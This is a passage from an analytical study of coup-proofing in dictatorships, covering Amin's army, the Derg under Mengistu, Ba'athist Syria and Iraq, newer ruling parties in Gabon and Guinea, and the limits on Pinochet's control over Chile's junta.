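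The secret services had the same bias. The largest was the State Research Bureau, also called the State Research Department, which had about 2,000 agents. Its official head, Francis Itabuka, came from Busoga in the south-east, but a Nubian, Farouk Minawa, actually commanded it. Giving the title to an outsider made the agency look less like the property of one group. Nubians also ran the Public Safety Unit and the military police. Together, these forces carried out most of the regime's terror against civilians, and they were also able to fight the army, which became important in 1974.

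### The mutiny of 1974 and the defeat of 1979

On the night of March 23, 1974, Brigadier Charles Arube led much of Kampala's garrison against Amin. The mutineers wanted to overthrow him and get rid of the foreign-born soldiers who had become influential. They took a large part of the city. The presidential guard, a marine regiment, the military police and the Public Safety Unit stayed with Amin and defeated them. Arube and at least 100 soldiers died.

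Lindemann's *The Ethnic Politics of Coup Avoidance* treats Arube's rebellion as the most prominent of several coup attempts by Lugbara officers whom Amin was pushing out. Lugbara officers did take part, but Arube was a Kakwa and a Christian. Amin's army was supposed to rest on Kakwa loyalty, yet Arube rebelled because other favourites were getting ahead of him. Amin could predict little from shared ethnicity about what an officer would do once insiders were competing with each other.

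Amin purged the army again, but he also made concessions. The most important was appointing Mustafa Adrisi, a Lugbara, as chief of staff, which suggests that the army could still influence him.

Harkness counts at least seven coup attempts against Amin and cites his regime as one of the most unstable in Africa, while Lindemann stresses that every attempt failed. Both are right, so whether stacking works depends on whether it is judged by coup attempts or by successful coups. Lindemann distinguishes a polarized army, in which two strong groups face each other, from a biased one, in which a single group holds the key posts. Obote's polarized army overthrew him. Amin's army was biased, so resentful officers could start a revolt but could not win over the most important units. On this view, a leader is in most danger when he has stacked half of his army, because the other half feels threatened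 and still has its weapons.

Rulers can also guard against coups by balancing the army ethnically instead of stacking it. Zambia spread its senior commands among ethnic groups, and all three of its coup attempts up to 2011 failed quickly. Lindemann argues that officers there had fewer ethnic grievances and that members of different groups watched one another, so a plotter could not recruit widely without being discovered. A ruler with a balanced army also has less to fear from rebellion, but he has to leave troops under commanders who don't depend on him.

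Amin's circle kept splitting. Adrisi, who became vice-president in 1977, had his own followers. When he was hurt in a car crash the next year, some of them suspected an assassination attempt, and Amin dismissed several of Adrisi's allies. Mutinies followed, and in October 1978 part of the army invaded Tanzania in circumstances that are still unclear.

Tanzania counterattacked with Ugandan exiles, many of them Acholi and Langi. Amin's army had averaged an estimated 20,000 men, but after March 1979 most of them deserted, defected or mutinied. Only about 1,000 Ugandan soldiers, with some Libyan and Palestinian support, defended Kampala on April 10 and 11 against three Tanzanian brigades and a battalion of exiles. Years of corruption, indiscipline and missing spare parts had weakened the army, and it might have lost anyway. But the recruits' backgrounds also mattered. Amin had assumed that men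 from Sudan, Zaire and the border district would fight for him because they had nothing else in Uganda, but when he began to lose, they could cross the border and go home.

Amin's case supports Roessler only in part. The Acholi and Langi rebelled from outside, within two years of the coup and again in 1979, but they had been Amin's victims from the start, not his partners. His partners, the Alur, Madi and Lugbara officers, mostly responded to exclusion by plotting coups from inside the army, as Harkness would expect.

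### The Derg and its first chairmen

The Derg began in June 1974 as a committee of delegates from about forty units of the army, air force, navy, police and territorial forces. Each unit had to send three men, ranking from private to major. The organizers left out senior officers because they thought them too close to Emperor Haile Selassie. This would make about 120 delegates, the number usually given, but historians who have looked more closely put the figure slightly below 110. The Derg never admitted new members, so every death or expulsion made it smaller.

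In a committee of this size, most members can leave resistance to others. The method of selection probably also weakened resistance, because a delegate spoke for his unit but did not command it. After months in the capital, he might not know whether his comrades would still follow him. In a junta of service chiefs, by contrast, each member can normally give orders to the forces he represents.

The Derg's members elected Mengistu as chairman and Major Atnafu Abate as his deputy. But when they deposed the emperor on September 12, 1974, they made a popular general, Aman Andom, head of the new government. Like the young officers in Bangladesh and Egypt who recruited a general, they wanted his rank and reputation. Aman wanted real authority, and he quarrelled with the majority over the Derg's size, the rebellion in Eritrea and the fate of the emperor's imprisoned officials. He also looked for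 support in army units outside the committee.

In mid-November he withdrew to his house. On November 23 the Derg sent troops to arrest him, and he died in the fighting. That night the Derg also executed about sixty prisoners, most of them former ministers, generals and aristocrats. The killings gave its members less reason to expect mercy from any other government, and so more reason to stay together.

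Mengistu acted as chairman for a few days in November. Then another general, Tafari Benti, took the post, with Mengistu and Atnafu as vice-chairmen. Tafari was supposed to be a figurehead and mostly remained one for two years.

In July 1976 the Derg executed Major Sisay Habte, who had led its political committee, for allegedly plotting against it. The evidence for the charge came from the men who gained by his death. Sisay had been one of the few members with enough standing to rival Mengistu.

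### A majority without guards

Members who feared Mengistu then tried to restrain him by changing the rules. Captain Mogus Wolde Mikael led a committee that redesigned the Derg. All Derg members would sit in a congress that acted as the legislature. A standing committee of 17 would govern, and a group of 40 would link the two, apparently to reassure ordinary soldiers on the Derg who feared losing their say. The plan also defined, and so limited, the powers of the two vice-chairmen.

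The Derg announced the new structure on December 29, 1976. Mogus took over the political affairs committee, and his ally Captain Alemayehu Haile became secretary-general, a post whose vague limits could have given him enormous power. These allies could give Tafari real power as chairman. Mengistu was left to direct the ministers who carried out policy. At a mass rally soon afterwards, Tafari called for reconciliation among the revolutionary factions. Alemayehu and Mogus appeared with him, but Mengistu did not attend.

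Collegial rule worked here as intended. Colleagues noticed a rising strongman, agreed among themselves to act and used a formal procedure to cut his powers. But they did not remove his influence over the soldiers guarding the palace where the Derg met. One of his supporters, Lieutenant Colonel Daniel Asfaw, was in charge of security there.

On February 3, 1977, Mengistu's opponents came to the palace for a meeting. Accounts differ on the details, and the government at first described a gun battle. In the version most historians accept, Mengistu left the room, and armed men came in, took Tafari, Alemayehu, Mogus and several others away, and shot them. The government announced that it had defeated a plot, and Mengistu became chairman.

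The majority had the votes but lost, partly because Mengistu could use soldiers before its supporters could respond. Suppose that Tafari's friends could have brought 5,000 troops to the palace within two hours, and that Mengistu had fifty men outside the door. For those two hours, Mengistu's fifty men would have faced no opposing force. By the time the 5,000 heard what had happened, the men they might have rescued would have been dead. They would have had to fight for a faction without a leader, against a man already on the radio as head of state. The officers who could have led a response were the first to die, and everyone else had a strong reason to stay put.

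The order in which the majority acted also helped Mengistu. He learned from the reorganization that he was losing, and he then had five weeks with his armed supporters still in place. If his opponents had replaced the head of security before changing the rules, he would have had less force to use against them. Alemayehu seems to have underestimated him, and perhaps looked down on him as the less educated man. Having just won a vote, Alemayehu may also have found it hard to believe that it did not matter.

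The armed men at the meeting decided who died that afternoon, but they do not fully explain why the garrison in Addis Ababa did not move against Mengistu in the following days. Some units may have supported him, since he was a forceful speaker with allies among the radicals. Others may have been too frightened or confused to act. If the army had been united against him, the killings would probably have failed.

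That left Atnafu, the other vice-chairman. In the model of expulsions described earlier, a weak officer should refuse to help a strong one remove their colleagues, because he will be next. Atnafu had commanded some loyalty in the capital's Fourth Division and had helped organize a large peasant militia, but with the other leading members dead, he had few partners left. Mengistu's government executed him on 11 or 12 November 1977, while the army was fighting a Somali invasion. The Derg lasted another ten years, but no remaining member could rival its chairman.

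### The generals' revolt of 1989

Mengistu had eliminated the men who could outvote him, but he still needed generals, because he was fighting rebels in Eritrea and Tigray with one of the largest armies in Africa, and the communist party he later founded could not command it for him. By 1989 the army had suffered several disastrous defeats, and many of its commanders wanted a negotiated peace.

On May 16, hours after Mengistu left for a visit to East Germany, senior officers tried to overthrow him. They included the chief of staff, Merid Negussie, and the air force commander, Amha Desta. The plotters gathered at the defence ministry in the capital, while the army in Eritrea, under General Demissie Bulto, joined the revolt from Asmara. Troops loyal to Mengistu surrounded the ministry. Merid and Amha killed themselves, Demissie died in Asmara, and Mengistu flew home, still in power.

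After twelve years of one-man rule, senior officers could still organise a coup attempt against Mengistu. Men he had promoted to the highest posts agreed on a date and recruited commanders hundreds of kilometres apart. His security services either missed the plot or learned of it too late to stop it. Yet the officers waited until he was abroad, which suggests that they doubted they could capture him in the capital, and the forces guarding the city defeated them within a day or so. His control was strongest around the palace, as it had been in 1977, and much weaker over the army at the front.

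After his victory, Mengistu removed much of the army's leadership, arresting many senior officers and having twelve generals executed in 1990. Their replacements took over a demoralized force that was already losing the war. On May 21, 1991, with the rebels closing in on Addis Ababa, Mengistu fled to Zimbabwe.

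## Ruling parties as a counterweight to the army

Most personalist dictators who found a ruling party want to reduce the threat from the army, according to Democratic Audit's *What happens when a strongman dictator creates his own political party?* (2017). Idi Amin never founded one, so he had to rely on purges and rival armed units. But it is not obvious how an unarmed party could protect a leader from officers who command tanks.

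### What a party gives a leader

A party gives the leader supporters whose careers depend on him. If he falls, a colonel can often keep his rank under the next ruler, but a party secretary may lose his salary, government contracts and children's school places. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Dictatorial Survival Strategies in Challenging Conditions*, argue that dictators who cannot trust their armed supporters bring in unarmed ones to balance them. Civilians in the inner circle cannot easily overthrow the leader by themselves, and their interests differ from those of the officers, which makes it harder for the whole group to unite against him.

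Party members are also useful as informers. They can report strangers in a village or unusual meetings in a ministry. Some parties have cells in the army, and if these cells report to party headquarters, the leader can learn about a battalion without asking its commander.

A party can also rank its members without regard to their military rank. If a civilian and a general both belong to a party whose committees have authority over the army, the civilian can give the general orders, which he normally could not do. A leader confirmed by a party congress or an election can also claim that he no longer owes his position to the officers who first chose him.

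Finally, a party can bring crowds into the streets. Officers prefer coups that nobody opposes, because soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd. In the earlier bargaining example, an officer stages a coup only if his chance of success is above 0.80. Suppose his chance is 0.85 if the streets are empty and 0.55 if his troops meet a crowd. If he thinks there is a 10 percent risk of a crowd, his overall chance is 0.82 and he goes ahead. If a party raises that risk to 50 percent, his chance drops to 0.70 and he waits.

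Alfredo Stroessner, the general who ruled Paraguay from 1954 to 1989, used the Colorado Party, an old party he had reorganized, as a counterweight to the army. When two of his top officers publicly criticized a treaty he had signed, the party brought about 50,000 people to a demonstration in the capital. This showed that the party could mobilize a large crowd, though the turnout was weak evidence of Stroessner's popularity because public officials and their families had to attend. The army dropped its objections after the demonstration.

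Officers can sometimes stop a leader from founding a party. General Gustavo Rojas Pinilla, who led a military government in Colombia in the 1950s, twice proposed one. The second time, more than a hundred angry officers met with him for several hours, and he dropped the plan. Geddes and colleagues attribute his failure to the unity of the Colombian army.

### Syria's Military Committee

The Arab Socialist Ba'ath Party, which Michel Aflaq and other Syrians founded in 1947, wanted to unite the Arab countries under a secular, socialist government. When Syria merged with Egypt in 1958, Aflaq dissolved the party's Syrian branch to satisfy Nasser. Some Ba'athist officers whom the new state had posted to Egypt resented this, and five of them formed a secret Military Committee without telling Aflaq. The five included Muhammad Umran, Salah Jadid and Hafez al-Assad, all from Syria's Alawite minority.

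Syria left the union in 1961. On March 8, 1963, the committee seized power together with pro-Nasser and independent officers. A larger revolutionary council governed in public, while the committee made the main decisions in private. Its members gained control of military appointments and replaced hundreds of officers, often with Ba'athists. In July, the government defeated a coup attempt by pro-Nasser officers and executed 27 people.

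Few civilian members remained from before 1958, so the officers could fill the revived party with their own followers. Umran told the civilian leaders that the committee existed, and in December 1964 his colleagues removed him and sent him abroad. In 1965 Jadid moved from chief of staff to a senior post in the party's Syrian leadership. Aflaq's allies, who controlled a separate leadership for the whole Arab world, tried to regain control. They dissolved the Syrian leadership, made Umran defence minister and began transferring Jadid's supporters out of key units. On February 23, 1966, Jadid's officers overthrew them in fighting that killed about 400 people.

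Jadid now ran the party, while Assad, who already commanded the air force, became defence minister. After Israel defeated Syria in 1967, the two men's factions blamed each other. Assad survived an attempt to dismiss him, then replaced Jadid's allies in the important commands. He made his friend Mustafa Tlass chief of staff and made party officials go through him to deal with army units. In February 1969 his troops occupied the offices of the party's newspapers and the radio station. Abd al-Karim al-Jundi, a security chief allied with Jadid and another of the five founders, killed himself soon afterwards.

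Jadid still had a majority in the party. He called a congress, which opened on October 30, 1970, and voted to remove Assad and Tlass from their posts. Assad had already placed troops around the hall. On November 13, just after the congress ended, he began arresting Jadid and his allies, and met no armed resistance. Jadid remained in prison until his death in 1993. As in Ethiopia in 1977, the losing side had won the vote, but its opponent controlled the soldiers near the meeting.

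### Saddam Hussein's rise through the party

The Iraqi branch of the Ba'ath first took power in February 1963 and lost it that November. It had a militia of about 34,000 men, which many officers resented, and its leaders had begun to fight among themselves. Abdul Salam Arif, the officer the Ba'athists had made president, used the army to remove them. In the years that followed, Saddam Hussein, a young civilian organizer, helped build up the party's own security organization.

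The party returned to power on July 17, 1968, with the help of two outsiders who held key posts in military intelligence and the Republican Guard. It removed both within two weeks. General Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr became president and chairman of a Revolutionary Command Council of five officers. In November 1969 the council admitted the party's leaders and grew to fifteen members, most of them civilians. Saddam, a relative of Bakr's, became deputy chairman. Bakr had previously needed the votes of two other officers for a majority, but now he could win without any other officer's vote as long as the civilians supported him.

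Bakr and Saddam then removed the leading officers one at a time. In April 1970 the defence minister, Hardan al-Tikriti, and the interior minister, Salih Mahdi Ammash, became vice-presidents. These apparent promotions separated Hardan from the army and Ammash from the police. Hardan lost his new post in October, and gunmen killed him in Kuwait the following March. Ammash left the government in 1971 and became an ambassador.

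Meanwhile, the Ba'ath Party extended its control over the army. It reserved the military academy for its supporters and made it a capital crime for soldiers to work for any other party. Ba'athists in the army reported to the party as well as to their commanders.

The most serious attack on Bakr came from a civilian. On June 30, 1973, Nadhim Kzar, the head of General Security, took the defence and interior ministers hostage and planned to have Bakr killed at Baghdad airport. Bakr's plane was late, and Kzar fled towards Iran with his hostages. He killed the defence minister, Hammad Shihab, before government forces caught him. Like Ioannidis in Greece, Kzar turned a security service against the man it was supposed to protect, but he did not have the army's support.

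Leaders tend to gain personal control after failed coups, and after this one Bakr's deputy, Saddam, gained as well. The government accused Abdul Khaliq al-Samarra'i, Saddam's chief civilian rival, of involvement and imprisoned him. Only Bakr and Saadoun Ghaydan, the interior minister, were left of the five officers on the original council. In October 1977 Bakr gave the defence ministry to Adnan Khairallah, Saddam's cousin and brother-in-law.

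Bakr resigned on July 16, 1979, officially because of his health, and Saddam took over his posts. The council's secretary, Muhyi Abdul-Hussein Mashhadi, had reportedly asked for a vote on the succession. On July 22, Saddam gathered hundreds of party officials in a hall in Baghdad. Mashhadi, by then a prisoner, confessed to a plot with Syria. Saddam had the names of other supposed plotters read out, and guards led them from the room while those who remained shouted their loyalty. A special court sentenced 22 people to death, including five members of the council. Party officials from around the country joined the firing squads, which made them complicit and gave them less reason to expect mercy from Saddam's enemies.

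### Why an officer won in Syria and a civilian in Iraq

Assad and Saddam both came to control the army and the party, but Assad started from the army and Saddam from the party. Much of the difference probably lies in who controlled the party's members inside the army. In Syria, the officers had organized themselves before they rebuilt the civilian party, and by 1970 Assad had cut the party's leaders off from the barracks. Jadid could pass resolutions, but he had few commanders left to carry them out. In Iraq, the civilians had their own organization before the coup and remembered how the army had thrown them out in 1963. They made sure that a general's subordinates could report him to someone outside the chain of command.

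Saddam also had a general on his side. Bakr had the rank and reputation to dismiss other officers, and Saddam worked through him for most of the 1970s. A civilian of Saddam's age probably could not have removed Hardan or Ammash alone. Jadid had been a general, but he gave up his military post for a party one and left the defence ministry to his rival.

Assad and Saddam also relied on relatives, so neither case shows that control of the party was enough by itself. Assad's brother Rifaat commanded troops near Damascus, and Khairallah gave Saddam a family hold on the Iraqi army.

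### Parties founded after the coup

The Ba'ath had existed for years before it took power in either country, but most military plotters have no such party. Among groups that seized power after 1946 without one, 38 percent later founded a party, 9 percent took over an existing one and 52 percent did neither. Geddes and colleagues expect leaders to found parties mainly when factions divide the army, because sharing power with senior officers then gives little protection against coups by junior officers. In Benin, Kérékou survived several coup attempts before he started a party in 1974. He put six close friends in its politburo and used its support to remove the most dangerous officers.

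Somalia shows how a leader can use a party to dissolve a junta in stages. After the 1969 coup, General Siad Barre had to consult a council of 25 officers. In 1976 he founded a party and transferred the council's powers to the party's 75-member executive committee. The most powerful officers kept seats there, so they had less reason to resist, but they now shared decisions with Barre's civilian supporters. He then moved power to a five-member politburo that included himself and his son-in-law, the head of internal security. Over time he replaced the officers on it with civilians.

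Factions are hard to measure directly, so Geddes and colleagues use the leader's rank before the coup as a proxy. A junior officer can usually keep the top post only if the normal hierarchy has broken down. Among 135 leaders who founded regimes by force, two-thirds of the low-ranking officers created a party, compared with just over a quarter of the middle- and high-ranking ones. This fits the theory, but junior officers may also have been more radical and more attracted to the one-party states of their time.

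The timing of party creation also suggests that leaders want parties for elections. Regimes without a party were more likely to create one in the year of a leader's election or the year before (31 percent) than at other times (4 percent).

Parties usually accompany other protections against a coup:

| | Party founded after the seizure | Never had a party |
|---|---|---|
| Leader personally controls internal security | 72% | 27% |
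| Leader creates a loyal paramilitary force | 52% | 17% |
| Coup attempts that succeed | 22% | nearly 29% |
| Coup attempts that succeed after five years in power | 20% | 35% |
| Chance that the regime collapses in a given year | 4.5% | 10.1% |

If these collapse rates stayed constant, a regime with a new party would last about 22 years on average, and one without a party about 10. Regimes whose parties existed before the seizure of power are even less likely to collapse. Their yearly risk is 3.8 percent if the party began by contesting elections and 1.9 percent if it began as a rebel movement.

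The effect on coups is less certain than the table suggests. In the main statistical models, coups are less common after a leader founds a party, but the result is significant only at the 10 percent level, and only when failed attempts are counted along with successful ones. Geddes and colleagues also compare the risk for 67 leaders before and after they founded a party, and again find it lower afterwards. This comparison rules out fixed differences between leaders, but a new guard or secret police that the leader set up at about the same time could still explain the drop.

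New parties seem to deter coups by insiders who want to replace the leader, but not coups that aim to end the regime. This makes sense if a party mainly weakens the leader's colleagues, since junior officers from excluded ethnic groups gain nothing from it. Sudduth's *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won’t prevent your overthrow* draws the same distinction for such institutions in general, and reports that more than 62 percent of coups between 1946 and 2010 changed the regime. In the earlier count of coups against autocracies from 1970 to 2006, the share was about half. On either figure, much of the risk of a coup remains after a leader creates a party.

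The leader keeps a new party weak by controlling its posts. Frantz and Geddes note in *How the Legacy of Dictatorship Influences Democratic Parties in Latin America* that Rafael Trujillo, an army commander, founded the Partido Dominicano soon after seizing power in the Dominican Republic in 1930. Under Trujillo, who ruled for 31 years, officials had to sign undated letters of resignation before they took office, so he could dismiss any of them at once.

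### Gabon and Guinea

General Brice Clotaire Oligui Nguema, who commanded Gabon's Republican Guard, overthrew President Ali Bongo in August 2023 and won a presidential election in April 2025. He founded his party, the Union démocratique des bâtisseurs (UDB), that July, too late to help him win the presidency but in time for the parliamentary elections that autumn.

By May 2026 the UDB held more than 70 percent of the seats in both chambers, according to Info241's *Gabon : L’UDB d’Oligui Nguema essoufflé, se rêve déjà d’un grand congrès*. Gabon Media Time's *Absorptions à l’UDB* gives it only 55 seats in the National Assembly, which may be the first-round result alone. At the end of November 2026, several smaller parties moved to merge with it. Gabon Media Time's *Gabon : l’ogre UDB absorbe l’UPR de Gervais Oniane* (2026) reported that one of them held its congress under a slogan naming Oligui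 as the "single leader".

The UDB has been less impressive outside parliament. Info241 wrote that it relied on its founder's popularity and that observers had noticed empty chairs at recent ceremonies in the capital. Its first congress, planned for July 2026, had not taken place by the start of December. But it has been building local branches, and in July an official in Libreville asked members to register for an official list, according to Gabon Media Time's *UDB : un premier an d’ancrage célébré sous le signe de la rigueur* (2026). A party needs such branches and lists before it can bring out a crowd at short notice, as Stroessner's party did.

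In Guinea, Mamadi Doumbouya, a former special forces commander who took power in 2021, has relied on a coalition, Generation for Modernity and Development (GMD). It backed his successful presidential campaign in December 2025. Benin Web TV's *Guinea* (2026) reports that the authorities dissolved the three main opposition parties in March 2026. GMD and its allies then won at least 100 of the 147 seats in the May 31 legislative elections, according to provisional results in WAM's *Guinea president's coalition wins legislative majority* (2026). allAfrica's later report, *Guinée* (2026), put their share above 80 percent.

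These victories gave both presidents civilian allies who owe them their seats, but they do not show that either president has become independent of his officers. Both men came from elite units, and a party might help them against the rest of the army, but they also needed one to present their governments as a return to constitutional rule. Officers losing influence over policy to party officials, as happened in Somalia, would be better evidence.

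### When a party turns against its leader

A party also gives the leader's opponents regular meetings and a recognized way to vote against him. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, notes that single-party regimes do fall to palace coups. She argues that a party can make a dictator's promises believable if it controls appointments to high office, including his own, though a party with that much power can also remove him.

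Geddes and colleagues reply that leaders accept an independent party only when they are weak, and that a party founded by a sitting dictator is rarely that independent. Dictators control appointments to the party's executive committee in 45 percent of regimes where they created the party after taking power, compared with 28 percent where the party came first. This difference supports their argument, but in more than half of the regimes with new parties, the coders did not find that the leader controlled these appointments.

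A leader who adds a party creates a second group that might remove him. In Syria, the Ba'ath party congress turned against Assad but could not enforce its decision. In Iraq, Saddam's largest purge of the leadership targeted the Ba'ath, the party through which he had risen, though the alleged plot may not have been real. A party makes a leader safer only if it and the army do not act together against him. Kaire's findings suggest that each often leaves the risk to the other or distrusts the other too much to act.

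Even a loyal party may do little to protect a ruler from his own guards. Gabon's old ruling party had been in power for 55 years and had absorbed smaller parties before the election of August 2023, but it could not stop Oligui from overthrowing Ali Bongo that month. Edgard Moukoumbi, formerly one of its leading members, left the party in October 2025 and joined the UDB in May 2026 while serving as Oligui's minister of public works, according to Gabon Media Time's *Gabon : l’ancien pdgiste Edgard Moukoumbi rejoint l’UDB*. Politicians who join a party for the posts it offers can easily move to the next ruler's party.

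## Chile and the limits of Pinochet's control over his junta

Augusto Pinochet ruled Chile for sixteen and a half years without founding a party. He commanded the army, the largest of the services, and the secret police, DINA, answered to him. Most scholars therefore treat his government as one-man rule. In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, Barros concludes instead that Pinochet's fellow commanders could still block him and that they bound both him and themselves with their own rules. Barros started his research with the usual view but changed his mind as he read the junta's own records, including transcripts of its meetings that a retired officer lent him.

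### From four equals to a president

The minutes of the junta's two meetings on September 13, 1973, two days after the coup, show the four commanders governing as a committee. Cristi (1998) published them in *La génesis de la Constitución de 1980*. Any commander could act alone in an emergency and tell the others afterwards. Ministers had to propose three names for each important post, and the junta chose among them. Pinochet presided, but Cuevas (1974), in *El estatuto jurídico de la Junta de Gobierno*, describes his title at this stage as symbolic. That November the junta declared that it held all executive and legislative power and the power to change the constitution. Its decree laws needed the signatures of all four members.

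The officers at first expected the chairmanship to rotate. Barros links the end of that idea to the rules they made in 1974, when they had to define the powers of the junta's president. The main result was Decree Law 527, the junta's statute, in June of that year. Cuevas, who advised the junta on legislation, explains that the presidency was now neither elective nor rotating, but belonged to the member who came first in an order of precedence, Pinochet. According to Cuevas, the official reasoning was that lawmaking consists of debate and suits a committee, whereas executive work needs one person to take responsibility for the results.

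The statute divided the president's powers according to how far he had to involve the others:

| What Pinochet needed | Examples |
|---|---|
| Nobody's consent | Issuing regulations, conducting foreign relations, declaring a state of siege against a foreign attack |
| To consult the junta, without having to follow its advice | Appointing judges, pardoning individuals, deploying the armed forces |
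| The junta's agreement | Appointing ministers, governors and diplomats, ratifying treaties, declaring a state of siege over unrest at home |

The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights instead lists judges and the deployment of forces among the matters that required the junta's agreement. On either reading, Pinochet gained control of daily government. Ministers needed the other commanders' approval to take office but stayed only as long as Pinochet had confidence in them.

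The other three junta members kept their share of lawmaking, and each had a veto because Article 2 required unanimity. Cuevas calls this rule "draconian" but thinks it suited a government of this kind. The commanders also avoided giving the army a permanent right to the presidency. A new commander entered the junta at the bottom of the order of precedence, so if Pinochet had died, Admiral Merino of the navy would have become president, not the next head of the army. In Peru's military government, by contrast, the army commander was president and the heads of the navy and air force served under him as ministers.

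The unanimity rule also protected Pinochet. Requiring everyone's consent preserves whatever arrangement is already in place, and the rule took effect just as he gained the presidency. The other junta members could refuse him new laws, but they could not legally take the presidency back without his signature.

In December 1974 the junta gave Pinochet the title of President of the Republic. He gained prestige, since Chileans associated the title with elected heads of state, but his powers were still those of the statute, and the other members kept their votes. A 1976 decree law exempted all four men from their services' retirement rules, so that a member would leave only through death, resignation or permanent disability. Pinochet could now command the army indefinitely, but he could not use an age limit to remove a colleague.

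The junta's written rules did not always make Pinochet consult its other members. In August 1975 he and General Leigh of the air force came close to an open clash. Leigh resented Pinochet's tendency to run a "one-man show", as the American intelligence memorandum *Chile After Two Years of Military Rule* (Office of the Historian, 1975) calls it. According to the memorandum, Pinochet apparently gave in to all three of his colleagues and promised to consult them more regularly on important decisions and appointments. The statute already required their agreement to many appointments, so it seems to have taken a joint demand to make him follow that rule.

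### The referendum and Leigh's removal

In January 1978 Pinochet asked Chileans to vote on a statement that they backed him against "international aggression" and reaffirmed the legitimacy of his government. Leigh and Merino opposed holding the vote, according to Papers Past's *Resounding yes to Pinochet stand*. The Transnational Institute's *Letelier Probe Threatens Pinochet Rule* adds that Leigh publicly called the vote stupid.

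At least two junta members opposed Pinochet, so he could not have passed a decree law and had to treat the referendum as an executive matter. The remaining legal obstacle was the comptroller general, Héctor Humeres, whose office reviewed the legality of executive decrees. In September 1973 Humeres had offered to register the junta's decree laws without ruling on their legality, but he now ruled the referendum illegal. Pinochet's former labour minister, Sergio Fernández, replaced him and reversed the ruling, as the Press's *Cabinet change in Santiago* (1978) reports.

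About 75 percent voted for Pinochet. This is poor evidence of what Chileans thought, since the government had destroyed the electoral rolls in 1974 and banned party activity. But the vote gave him a claim to authority that did not come from his fellow commanders. They kept all their formal powers, but the vote showed that their veto did not stop him when he could act without a new law. Despite his objections, Merino joined Pinochet at the victory rally, while Leigh stayed away.

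Leigh lost his post on July 24. The Inter-American Commission records his departure as a resignation, but he left against his will after Merino and General Mendoza, the head of the Carabineros, sided with Pinochet. A clause in the 1974 statute for settling doubts about when to replace a member, mentioned by Cuevas, may have given the other three some legal cover. General Fernando Matthei took over the air force, and most of its other generals left. Pinochet had imposed Matthei's candidacy, according to BioBioChile's *Fernando Matthei, former member of Pinochet's Military Junta, dies aged 92* (2017). Three days after the change, El Cronista (1978) ran a front-page headline about generals' and admirals' total support for Matthei, though a newspaper under military rule could hardly have printed the opposite.

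Leigh's removal is the best evidence for the one-man view. Pinochet got rid of his most outspoken critic, a founding member of the junta who commanded his own service, and chose the successor. But he could not do it alone, because if Merino and Mendoza had supported Leigh, Pinochet would have had to use the army against the other three services or give way, as he had in 1975.

It is less clear why Merino and Mendoza helped Pinochet remove Leigh. In the model of expulsions described earlier, weaker members should refuse to help the strongest one remove a colleague, because they may be next. One possible explanation is that the air force kept its vote. Its new commander joined the junta, though he now ranked last, and under the unanimity rule he could veto laws as Leigh could. Merino and Mendoza lost a difficult colleague without reducing the number of commanders who could stop Pinochet.

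### The constitution of 1980

Jurists had been drafting a new constitution for the junta since September 1973. *Constitutionalization without Transition* (Barros 2002) traces the decision to enact one to a dispute among the officers. In 1976 they issued a set of partial constitutional acts to placate foreign critics, and unintentionally started a serious argument about how long the military should rule and who should hold which powers. The international reaction to the Letelier assassination intensified the argument. During these disputes, Pinochet tried to take both executive and legislative power for himself, but the commanders of the navy and air force stopped him. The junta settled the final text in July and early August 1980.

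Voters approved the new constitution on September 11, with 67 percent in favour. There were still no electoral rolls, and officials counted blank ballots as votes in favour. The decree promulgating it (República de Chile, 1980) cites Decree Law 527 and the junta's approval of the text, so even the constitution formally rested on the authority of all four commanders.

When the 1980 constitution took effect on March 11, 1981, Pinochet gained a presidential term of eight years. He could also declare on his own authority that internal peace was in danger, and then detain people, banish them within the country or expel them. He gave up his seat on the junta to another army general, whom he could replace at any time. The Inter-American Commission saw this as a sign that power remained concentrated in him. The arrangement let him block any law, but it did not help him pass one that the navy, air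 force or police opposed.

The other commanders kept their joint control of legislation and constitutional amendments, which still required a unanimous vote. Pinochet also needed the junta's agreement to appoint a new commander of any service, choose a comptroller general or declare a state of siege.

The navy, air force and police commanders had less control over who would be president after 1989. The three service commanders and the head of the Carabineros, the national police, were to choose a single candidate unanimously, and voters would then accept or reject him. If they could not agree, the National Security Council would choose by simple majority. For this decision it had eight members: the president, the four members of the junta, the president of the Supreme Court, the chairman of the Council of State and the comptroller general. Pinochet and his army general on the junta could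 therefore win with the three civilians' votes, even if the navy, air force and police all objected.

This makes it hard to tell how much the commanders wanted Pinochet when they nominated him in August 1988. Earlier that month, Merino had rejected the Catholic Church's plea for a consensus candidate, saying "It is too late," according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Merino may have preferred Pinochet or thought that opposing him would achieve nothing.

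The constitution also restricted the commanders as a group. They could no longer amend it without a plebiscite, and a constitutional court had to review the organic laws, which filled in the details of the system. Pinochet directly appointed only one of the court's seven judges. In 1985 the Inter-American Commission described the court's main powers as very limited. Barros, looking back on the whole period, argues that the court could enforce the constitution even against the government, and that its review prevented the junta from settling the outcome of the 1988 plebiscite on its own.

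Officers who could make any law they liked had little obvious reason to accept constitutional limits. Barros (2002) argues in *The Permanent Text* that they wrote the main part of the constitution to restrain future civilian politicians, not to keep Pinochet in power. Once the text existed, no commander could change it alone. Barros considers this division of power among the rulers the basic condition for a dictatorship to bind itself. A single ruler can repeal any rule he regrets, while four men who must all agree may be unable to.

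### What the legislative records can show

The junta's commanders evidently put a great deal of effort into Pinochet's bills, which suggests that their approval was more than the formality we would expect if he had ruled alone. Over three hundred bound volumes of legislative papers contain the commanders' proposed amendments, their lawyers' objections and reports on how far the four offices agreed.

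Amendments alone do not prove that the other commanders could refuse Pinochet, because a loyal subordinate can improve a leader's bill without being able to reject it. A list of bills that he wanted and lost would be better evidence, but the archive is poorly suited to compiling one because it mostly covers laws that the junta enacted. Such a list would also miss bills that Pinochet never sent because he expected a refusal, as well as objections that a commander kept to himself.

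Pinochet's failure to merge executive and legislative power is therefore more informative than any count of amendments. His colleagues' influence depended on keeping the two separate, he had strong reasons to want them merged, and the 1980 constitution left the junta's lawmaking powers in place.

### The night of the 1988 plebiscite

On October 5, 1988, Chileans voted on whether to give Pinochet another eight years in power. He lost by 54.7 percent to 43. American documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) describe plans by his close supporters to stage violence, declare a state of emergency and suspend the vote. An army general, Jorge Zincke, indirectly passed information about the plot to an election-monitoring group. According to a CIA informant, on the night of the vote the Carabineros refused an order to lift their cordon against street demonstrations, which made it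 harder to create the disorder the plan required.

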